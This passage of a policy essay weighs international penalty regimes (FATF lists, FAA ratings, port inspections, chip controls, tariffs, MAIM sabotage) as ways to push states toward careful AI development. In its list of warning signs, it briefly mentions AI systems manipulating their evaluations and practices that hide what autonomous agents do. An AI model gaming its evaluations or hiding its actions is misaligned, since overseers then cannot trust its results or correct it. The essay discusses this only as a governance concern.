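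A country comes under special review if, for example, 20 or more of its 40 technical grades are weak, or if it gets the lowest grade on at least six of the 11 outcomes. If it then makes too little progress on an agreed plan within a year, FATF puts it on the grey list, a public list of countries under increased monitoring. A country that repeatedly fails to improve can move to the blacklist, and FATF then asks all governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that only Iran, North Korea and Burma were on the blacklist at the end of October 2026.

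FATF does not fine countries. Grey-listing hurts a country mainly because foreign banks examine customers from that country more closely or turn them away. The country's own banks and companies then have a reason to press their government for reform. To leave the list, a country has to carry out all or nearly all of its plan, as Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had done by October 2026.

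### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the aviation regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It checks whether a regulator meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. FAA staff visit the regulator and look at its laws, the number and training of its inspectors, how it licenses pilots and airlines, and whether it follows up on the problems it finds. They do not rate the airlines themselves.

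The FAA rates a country as either Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot use their own flight numbers to sell seats on those airlines' flights. The country returns to Category 1 once it fixes the faults and passes another FAA assessment.

The European Union can go further and ban airlines from its airspace. The European Commission decides with the help of aviation experts from the member states, who use international audits and inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports. It may ban one unsafe airline, or every airline certified in a country whose regulator cannot or will not do its job. In June 2025 the EU's list had 169 banned airlines, 142 of them there because of weak oversight in 17 countries. A regulator gets its airlines off the list by showing that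 its supervision has improved, and a good airline can sometimes come off before the others. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let the national carrier Garuda back in 2009, and lifted the last of the bans in 2018.

### Shipping

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that is responsible for its safety, but some countries hardly supervise the ships they register. Other countries therefore inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain the dangerous ones. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding.

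The Paris group has long used a formula, rather than a committee's judgment, to identify countries that supervise their ships badly. The formula uses the number of a flag's ships that inspectors detained over three years, with a detention rate of 7% as the benchmark and an allowance for chance. With 1,000 inspections, a flag goes on the blacklist at 84 or more detentions and on the white list at 56 or fewer. With only 30 inspections, five detentions put a flag on the blacklist, but even having none does not put it on the white list.

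Sailing under a poorly rated flag adds points to a ship's risk score, which also depends on factors such as the ship's age and its owner's record. Inspectors visit the riskiest ships every five or six months and the safest every two or three years. A ship from a blacklisted flag that is detained for a third time within three years can be banned from the region's ports. The flag state loses fees when owners register their ships elsewhere. It can get off the blacklist by supervising its ships better or expelling the worst, so that enough of those remaining pass inspection.

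Of the three regimes, port inspection most resembles a risk charge, because the burden on each ship increases with its estimated risk. Its formula would also be hard for a rival government to manipulate. However, it needs many inspections to work, and a country with two leading AI developers has far fewer things to inspect than one with 2,000 ships. The FAA's rating is closer to a fine for falling below a standard, except that it restricts growth instead of taking money, which matters in a race. The country doing the rating may also profit, since American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico while Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States.

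### Whether states changed their rules

Grey-listing seems to be expensive. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It uses machine learning to select control variables from a large number of country characteristics. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list.

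*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a later paper published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates a smaller drop in bank and capital inflows, of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Even 2.6% is only about a third of the IMF estimate. Comparing flows just before and just after FATF announces a listing gives a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Part of the difference from the IMF estimate may be that the later paper's estimates are meant to isolate the effect of the listing itself, and banks may already have reacted to a bad evaluation by then. The smaller figures are probably the better estimate of the additional effect of being listed. A drop in inflows is also not an equal loss of income, since a country that borrows less also owes less.

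In a 2019 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Julia Morse found that FATF's list significantly increased the number of countries that made financing terrorism a crime in the way FATF's standards require. Listed countries also receive advice and diplomatic pressure, so market pressure might not have caused the change. But countries more dependent on international markets were more likely to change their laws, as one would expect if fear of losing capital was an important reason.

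The FAA's downgrades and the threat of them both seem to have prompted reforms, but the reforms did not always last. The FAA moved India to Category 2 in January 2014, when the Indian regulator had too few full-time inspectors. India's cabinet had approved 75 more posts eleven days earlier, when a downgrade already looked likely, and the FAA restored the country's rating in April 2015. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2010, restored its rating after four months, and downgraded it again in May 2021. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023 and regained Category 1 that September.

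### Whether crime and accidents fell

It is much harder to show that these regimes reduced the harm they exist to prevent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is very low after two decades of FATF standards, though nobody knows what the share would have been without them.

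An experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman gives better evidence on how firms behave. They posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for an untraceable company. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The pressure may therefore have changed what firms do as well as what laws require, but mainly in the places where it was applied.

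Fatal airline accidents are too rare to show whether a downgrade saved lives. Suppose a country's airlines make 500,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights. They would average five fatal accidents a decade, or 2.5 if better oversight halved the risk. In either case, about a third of decades would have three or four, so one country's record would reveal very little about whether the risk had fallen.

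Shipping offers more data because inspectors see the same ships repeatedly. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff examined about 4,000 inspections by Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001, and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at a ship's next inspection by 63%. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses linked a much larger set of inspections to accident records and found that being inspected modestly lowered a ship's chance of a very serious accident. These studies support frequent inspection, but they do not show that blacklisting a flag state makes its ships safer. Some owners respond to detentions by registering their ships in another country.

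### Wagman's proposals for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants AI governance to be modeled on financial regulation. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model because governments ran nuclear programs at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Like AI companies, banks compete fiercely across borders and create dangers that no single company or state can contain.

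The plan begins with shared commitments on risks that nearly everyone already takes seriously. Governments would turn these into criteria, and independent panels of experts from the public and private sectors would judge whether companies and states meet them. Those that comply would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face escalating penalties. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but insufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to keep up the pressure.

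In the later essay on the two countries, Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on when to brake instead of on how fast AI should advance. They would watch for early warning signs:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own;
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power.

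They would also watch for development practices that make it much harder for people to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing. If these indicators showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps before reaching it. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that states choose to comply.

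This comes close to a practice penalty, but the essays leave open how large the costs should be and who would impose them. In the running example, a penalty for lean development that rose from $1 billion to $2 billion and then to $4 billion would still fall short of the $11 billion needed when a state has a rival.

The two essays also differ on what to assess: the May essay argues for criteria based on real-world outcomes because technical rules would be obsolete within months, while the September essay includes development practices. The absence of disasters would be a poor test of care. FATF's outcomes are a better model because its assessors check whether supervision and investigation work in practice, without waiting for the crime rate to fall. AI assessors could similarly check whether a serious alert reaches someone with the authority to stop a test, while leaving developers free to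 choose the technology.

### Objections to copying FATF

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, recommends FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI but doubts that its lists would transfer easily. Grey-listing hurts a country because it reduces the flow of money into it. The nearest equivalent for AI might be limiting a country's access to advanced models or the cloud computing they run on. The G7 governments would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

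Even if they agreed, such a list would mostly hurt countries that rely on other countries' AI models. The United States and China develop their own, so losing access to foreign models would do them little harm. FATF also relies on thousands of banks that have their own reasons to avoid risky customers. It is not obvious who would do the same for AI, though insurers and large business customers might. Otherwise governments would have to impose each penalty themselves, at some cost to their own economies.

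FATF is also slow. A country can spend more than a year under evaluation and another year under review before FATF puts it on the grey list. FATF rated the United States in 2016 and again in 2026. AI developers may release several generations of models in two years, so an AI regime would need continuous access and much faster decisions.

Another objection is that lists reward paperwork. RUSI's *Opening the Door*, a commentary from a British security research institute, notes that the United Kingdom came out best in class in its 2018 evaluation but remained an attractive center for illicit money. FATF has since made its tests of effectiveness stricter. Under the new method, Singapore got the top grade on none of the outcomes, while Latvia got it on five. That suggests assessors no longer give top grades just for having a strong legal framework. RUSI still criticizes evaluations for relying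 on governments and regulated companies and for ending in closed meetings. The United Kingdom has invited outside researchers to submit evidence for its next evaluation, with a visit planned for June 2027. Researchers and former employees could also submit evidence for AI evaluations, and would sometimes know about practices that a company had left out of its documents.

The most serious objection here is that FATF lists mainly weak states. The Institute for Financial Integrity reported 22 places on the grey list in April 2026, including Haiti, South Sudan, Nepal and the British Virgin Islands. None was an individual member of FATF. But FATF has also listed members such as Türkiye and South Africa, which both belong to the G20. Listing also hurts some countries less than others. The United Arab Emirates attracted record foreign investment during its two years on the list.

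FATF's evaluation of the United States, published on December 1, 2026, shows how mild the consequences can be for a leading power. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States did well on nine of the 11 outcomes and 30 of the 40 recommendations. It received the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, as it had in 2016, and for supervising professions such as lawyers and accountants. FATF put it under enhanced follow-up, the stricter of its two ordinary tracks, and gave it three years to make certain improvements. The United States was not close to the grey list, since its two lowest grades and ten weak technical grades were well below the thresholds of six and twenty.

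The Financial Action Task Force could argue that a country with strong police, courts and bank supervision deserves a good overall result. But an AI regime would have to count some faults on their own, because averaging grades in this way could excuse a state that has excellent laboratories but no monitoring of dangerous tests.

The evaluation also did not stop the United States from weakening its own rules. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the Treasury permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners in August 2026, between the assessors' visit in March and FATF's approval of the report in October. According to Pycraft, the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, and the narrowed one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The assessors asked the United States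 to remove the exemption for Americans, but by then the Treasury had announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

### Russia as a test

FATF suspended Russia on February 24, 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before, and as of December 2026 its website still listed Russia as suspended. Russia cannot attend FATF's meetings or influence its policies. Under the original decision, which FATF (2024) reproduces, Russia still had to meet FATF's standards and stayed a full member of FATF's Eurasian partner body.

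FATF's suspension of Russia shows that an international body can act against a major power, but it did not penalize Russia for weak financial oversight. FATF condemned the war in Ukraine, arms trade with countries under United Nations sanctions, and malicious cyber activity. Russia could not have ended the suspension by supervising its banks better. FATF's last evaluation of Russia, in 2019, was fairly favorable.

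Blacklisting Russia would have been a more direct test. Ukraine repeatedly asked for it, but FATF declined in October 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024) reports that blacklisting requires the agreement of all FATF members. UNN's *Ukraine reacts sharply to FATF's decision not to blacklist Russia* cites a Reuters report that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the opponents. In 2023, *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Finance, alleged that Russia was seeking support from China and Saudi Arabia by pointing to their trade relations, and from India by threatening to change defense and commercial arrangements. The accusation comes from a country at war with Russia, but all three countries that Russia allegedly lobbied later opposed the listing.

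Power may not be the only reason Russia has avoided the blacklist. In *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia* (O'Donoghue, 2025), FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, says that suspension and listing are independent processes, and that countries are listed for faults in their financial systems. Ukraine's evidence largely concerned Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran and its funding of the Wagner mercenary group. Much of this is conduct by the Russian state rather than a failure to supervise private banks, so members could have had procedural as well as political doubts. An AI treaty would be less open to this dispute if it defined the forbidden practices in advance, but if decisions had to be unanimous, a state's allies could still protect it.

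In December 2025 the European Union acted alone and added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025). The Commission identified three faults: a financial intelligence unit that answers directly to the president, company ownership records that reforms had made less transparent, and weak regulation of crypto assets. It had to create a new category for countries that FATF has suspended but not listed. European banks and other regulated firms must now apply extra checks to business involving Russia.

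Aviation regulators had acted much faster, because neither the EU nor the FAA needs a country's allies to agree before penalizing it. In April 2022 the EU banned 21 Russian airlines after Russia's regulator let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. The FAA downgraded Russia to Category 2 the same month. But both had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war, so the penalties had almost no additional effect on Russia. A coalition that penalized unsafe AI practices could likewise avoid a veto by acting without the penalized state's allies, but it would need something left to withhold.

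### AI laws that fine companies for missing practices

California and the EU already have laws under which a developer can be fined for neglecting safety practices, even if its models have harmed no one. Unlike the three regimes above, these laws penalize companies rather than their governments.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so it would take 3,000 violations to cancel the $3 billion that lean development saves in the running example. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a company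 that promises little can comply easily. The state's public-nuisance suit against OpenAI could cost the company much more, because the suit targets profits.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company for breaching a duty, or for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum is $3 billion, the same amount that lean development saves. If the Commission caught only 60% of violations, the company would need revenue of about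 $167 billion before the maximum fine could deter it.

The Act would probably have done little to regulate the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, not internal research models. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but lets them decide what to do about those risks. In either case, a government owes other countries nothing if it has no such law or chooses not to enforce the one it has.

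## Which penalties leading AI states could face, and whether they would be imposed

No treaty obliges the United States or China to pay for the risks its AI developers take. Until one does, other governments can penalize these two countries only by withholding or damaging something they value. In the running example, a penalty deters a state with a rival only if the state loses more than $11 billion a round by choosing lean development over careful development, so a small penalty would not be enough. The penalty should also shrink when practices improve, and other countries should be able to undo it if the assessors were wrong.

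### Closing markets

Any government can keep a developer's products out of its own market, though only a large market gives it much influence. The European Union's market is large, and the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a measure can work quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy. The company made several of the changes the authority wanted, and the service returned after four weeks.

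Governments could scale a surcharge to risk, which they can't do with a ban. Suppose American developers sell $100 billion of AI services abroad each round, and foreign governments tax these sales at 1% if the United States requires careful development and at 13% if it tolerates lean development. The $12 billion difference would be enough to make the United States require careful development if the developers bore the whole tax and the American government counted their losses as its own. In practice, developers would pass some of the tax on to customers, so the countries imposing the surcharge would pay part of it. Those countries could lift the surcharge in a day and refund the money.

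Market access gives the United States and China little power over each other. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so China has no sales to block. Anyone can download the weights of many of the best Chinese models, so an American ban could stop companies from selling access to them but not keep the models from circulating. A surcharge would work best if a group of other rich countries used it against the United States.

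### Limits on chips

The United States has more power over China's supply of computing hardware, because American companies design the leading AI chips and American allies make the chips and the machines that produce them. Hardly anyone could penalize the United States by cutting off its supply. Taiwan could in theory, but it depends on American protection.

Chip limits can be made stricter or looser. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* discusses capping the number and performance of chips China may buy. It estimates that the US has 9 to 12 times China's computing power, and argues that letting China buy half as many chips as American customers do would be too generous. The essay is about keeping America's lead, but a coalition could adjust the same two limits for safety, for instance by raising a country's quota when inspectors find its developers careful.

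American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. The government began restricting sales in 2022, then agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that from then until May 2026 the government approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship.

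China then restricted its own companies' access to the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026). A threat to withhold chips is weaker if the target's government is already refusing many of them.

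In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centers abroad. A rule in force since November 19 requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could be diverted. A few days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, and six other companies in the region. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen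 even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over chips remained unresolved.

None of these controls depends on safety. Whether a Chinese company needs a license depends on where it is headquartered and how much computing power it rents, so a developer would face the same rule whether or not it monitored its tests. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive technology.

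Chip limits may also become less effective over time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares two paths to 2030. In one, the United States lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls and withdraws the licenses for H200s. The table shows the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms on each path.

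| China's own chip production | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows fast | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would more than triple the American lead if China's chip industry struggles, but would increase it by only about two-thirds if the industry does well. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between these two is more likely, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation.

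Officials can restore a license quickly, but not the lost time, and China would keep any chip factories it had built in the meantime.

### Throttling trade to get a slowdown

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed another use of economic pressure in October 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. They argue that the United States should seek a deal with China for both countries to slow down, and should be ready to restrict trade if China refuses. Their earlier work relied more on the appeal of cooperation. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) urged both governments to back a single leading laboratory.

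Under throttling meant to secure a slowdown, China would face restrictions for refusing to agree on a pace, even if its developers were careful, and could end them by agreeing. The threatened restrictions would have to be severe enough to overcome its reluctance, whatever the probability of a crossing. A penalty on unsafe practices would be small for a careful state, although moving fast would increase it, because speed makes a crossing more likely.

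Both rivals in the two-state example already prefer mutual care, so a fairly small threat might be enough to get a hesitant government to sign an agreement. Getting it to comply is harder, because each state gains 11 by breaking the agreement. Trade restrictions would have to punish violations as well as refusal to sign, and they would then begin to resemble a practice penalty, with the same need for inspectors.

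Tariffs can be set at any level and changed quickly. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China answered with 125%. In May they cut these to 30% and 10%. This shows that trade penalties are easy to reverse and that neither government could sustain the highest ones for long. McFaul (2026) warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Lost sales are not the same as lost income, but an average of more than $100 billion a year is a large loss to accept to change how a rival tests its models.

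Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. Later events fit that forecast. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also reached an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Negotiators could build on both, but would have to make them much more specific before anyone could prove a breach.

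### Sabotage

The harshest penalty under discussion is an attack on the AI project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They do so because the state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and threaten its rivals' survival. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing data centers.

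Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want those powers to make it more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

MAIM resembles a practice penalty in that it can be imposed before a disaster. But it threatens sabotage against any bid for superintelligence, careful or careless, because success would alarm rivals just as much either way. MAIM therefore gives states a reason to go slower but little reason to isolate their agents or monitor their tests.

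*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds its red lines the weakest part. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that reacting at that point would be very late, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers that circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten sabotage.

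MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for world dominance, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider attacks, which would raise the risk of war. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power.

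Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims, with China as the saboteur, and puts a probability on each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will attack American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

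Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They are one researcher's judgment, but if they are roughly right, this plausible chain of claims is more likely to fail than to hold.

Delaney also sets out replies to the critics, drawing partly on a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Vague red lines can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, and that uncertainty restrains it. A state can also reveal its limits gradually by starting with small cyberattacks. And AI computing is so concentrated that an attacker could do more damage than MIRI expects. These replies make MAIM more plausible as a last resort against a bid for dominance, but they give much less support for using it against ordinary carelessness, where the target has to know which practice to change.

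Sabotage could also make a crossing more likely. An attack on a data center might disable the systems that monitor its agents. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might not want data centers to have the strongest cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see inside and attack. But weak security also lets thieves copy model weights. And the destruction of a data center can't be undone if the accusation was false.

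### Before a crossing, and after one

A suitable penalty is useless if governments will not impose it. Suppose that in June 2026 an inspector had told European leaders that OpenAI's test agents shared a package server that had a route to the internet. No one had lost anything, few voters would have understood the complaint, and the company could have found experts to dispute it. A leader who taxed American AI over that server would have angered Washington and local businesses, and nobody would have noticed if the tax had prevented an accident.

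Recent history suggests that governments hold back from imposing penalties even when they have a grievance. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration declined to impose new sanctions or export controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a trade truce. Governments may be even less willing to penalize an unmonitored AI test, which, unlike espionage, has no victims and no deliberate culprit.

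The country that imposes a penalty also bears the burden of doing so, while every country shares the benefit. Making a lean state careful removes $9 billion a round in expected harm to others. A country that bears a twentieth of that harm gains only $450 million, so it would rather let another country confront the superpower. A rival in the race has the strongest motive to impose the penalty because it also avoids falling behind, and in the two-state example it gains 17 a round. But other countries will trust a rival's motives least.

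A crossing would produce victims and anger, but the state responsible would have the excuse that nobody intended it. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, and governments had to destroy crops and restrict the sale of meat. No state formally claimed compensation from the Soviet Union. The law was uncertain, and several affected countries ran nuclear plants themselves and may not have wanted to set a precedent. Countries with their own AI developers might show the same restraint. The response to the Hugging Face attack has been similar so far. California sued the company, but the joint appeal that foreign leaders launched in September set no penalty for any state.

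### Punishing states that were probably careful

A state with a good record may really have been careful, which is an even better excuse. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explain why others might have to punish it anyway. They study a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep the price high. Members can see the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean either that someone cheated or that customers bought less. The cartel can survive if, whenever the price drops below a trigger level, all members produce freely for a fixed time, at low profits, and then go back to cooperating.

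When the rule works, nobody cheats, so every price war follows bad luck, and the members know it. They still have to carry out the price war, because if they forgave low prices that were probably caused by bad luck, any member could cheat and blame the market. Porter had found this kind of pattern in an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, which alternated between high freight rates and price wars.

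Governments that cannot inspect each other's developers are in the same position as the cartel, except that they observe crossings instead of low prices. If a crossing penalty succeeds in making every state careful, every crossing is an accident, and governments must punish a state that they have good reason to think did nothing wrong. In the two-state example, the rivals can punish each other without outside help only by giving up care themselves, which lowers each one's payoff by 6 a round. A state that cheats gains 11 and raises the chance of a crossing by only 1.8 percentage points, so the punishment would have to last more than 100 rounds to deter cheating, and it would cause many more crossings.

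Penalties imposed by other countries would avoid that absurdity, but those countries would still be tempted to forgive. Once a crossing has happened, no penalty can undo it, and imposing one disrupts trade. The accused government can open its files and show that it took care, and other governments may expect to need the same forgiveness one day. The firms in Green and Porter's model follow their rule automatically, but diplomats can always meet and agree to make an exception, and each exception weakens the threat. If a government thinks there is an even chance that others will forgive a crossing, the penalty needed to deter it doubles, from 611 to about 1,222.

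Inspectors also make mistakes, so once all states are careful, every fine will again fall on a careful one. But with the error rates assumed earlier, a fine of 23 would be large enough, and it would be far easier to impose than a penalty of 611. A fined state could also appeal with evidence about its practices, and a successful appeal would correct the mistake without leading other states to think that carelessness goes unpunished.

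### Small penalties agreed in advance

If governments are reluctant to punish, small penalties that follow automatically from agreed rules may be the only ones they impose. The European Union has tried both large and small fines on its own members. Under its rules, countries that run excessive budget deficits can face large fines. In 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to such fines for France and Germany. In 2016 Spain and Portugal faced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, more than €2 billion in Spain's case, and the EU set both at zero. When asked that year why France had received more leeway, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker answered, "because it is France." But in 2015 the EU had fined Spain about €19 million because officials in Valencia had misreported spending. That fine was less than a hundredth of the maximum Spain faced in 2016, and it punished a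 specific fault that a government could admit and correct.

The 1978 crash of the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, contrasts with Chernobyl. A treaty already made states liable for damage their satellites do on the ground, whether or not they were careless. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981, during the Cold War. It may have paid because the sum was trivial for a superpower.

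Evidence from criminal justice on small penalties is mixed. Judges in Hawaii often overlooked breaches of probation because the penalty was years in prison. In 2004 one of them, Steven Alm, began promptly jailing people for a few days for every breach. In a randomized trial by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009), 21% of people in this program were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. But a later trial in four other places found no overall reduction in arrests. Judges seem more willing to impose small penalties, but these may not change behavior.

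The second half of that finding is a serious problem for AI, because under race pressure the penalty must exceed 11 in every round. Governments could begin with modest charges for clear breaches, such as unmonitored tests of dangerous agents, and agree in advance to increase them for repeated breaches. The first charges would not outweigh the benefit of a large lead in the race. Paying them would establish that the state accepts the assessors' authority, which has some value, but a government in a hurry could use the early rounds to pull ahead while penalties are low. The Financial Action Task Force's grey list is a precedent for consequences that follow from agreed grades, but it has yet to be tried on a country as powerful as the United States or China.

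### Rivals as judges

American and Chinese officials would each have an interest in finding the other careless. Officials can also be biased toward leniency. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export controls bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If officials can rush chip decisions for commercial and diplomatic reasons, they could also judge a friendly country's developers more leniently or an enemy's more harshly for the same reasons.

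Neutral assessors and simple standards would help, as would a rule that no government may penalize a practice it tolerates at home. Under that rule, the United States could not penalize China for unmonitored tests while American law allowed them. States in arbitration often each name one judge and let those two choose a third, and a panel chosen this way could settle disputes over a grade. This works less well when nearly every expert on frontier AI has worked for a company on one side, which may soon be the case.

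### Race controls presented as safety penalties

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety will become a pretext. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the idea of governing AI through computing hardware and partly to a gradual shift toward China as the main target. These two motives are hard to separate. Rhodium describes the view of Anthropic and many tech hawks that the United States can accept limits on its own speed only if China slows down too. On this view, an American safety measure is a reason to tighten controls abroad. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account tied to Chinese state television has warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke wants to keep such talks separate from economic competition.

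A penalty for unsafe AI practices cannot be fully separated from economic rivalry, because it works through trade or money. But its terms can show whether it is a safety measure or an economic one. A real safety penalty is reduced when practices improve, applies to the imposing country's own developers, and sends the money somewhere other than a rival's treasury. The November chip rule would not meet the first two conditions.

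The United States also cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds for other reasons. It could instead offer to relax existing controls for Chinese developers that pass an inspection, with a chip quota as the reward for careful development. China might find that easier to accept than a new punishment. But the United States would give up part of its lead, and an administration that tightened controls days before a summit does not look ready to do that.

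### Retaliation

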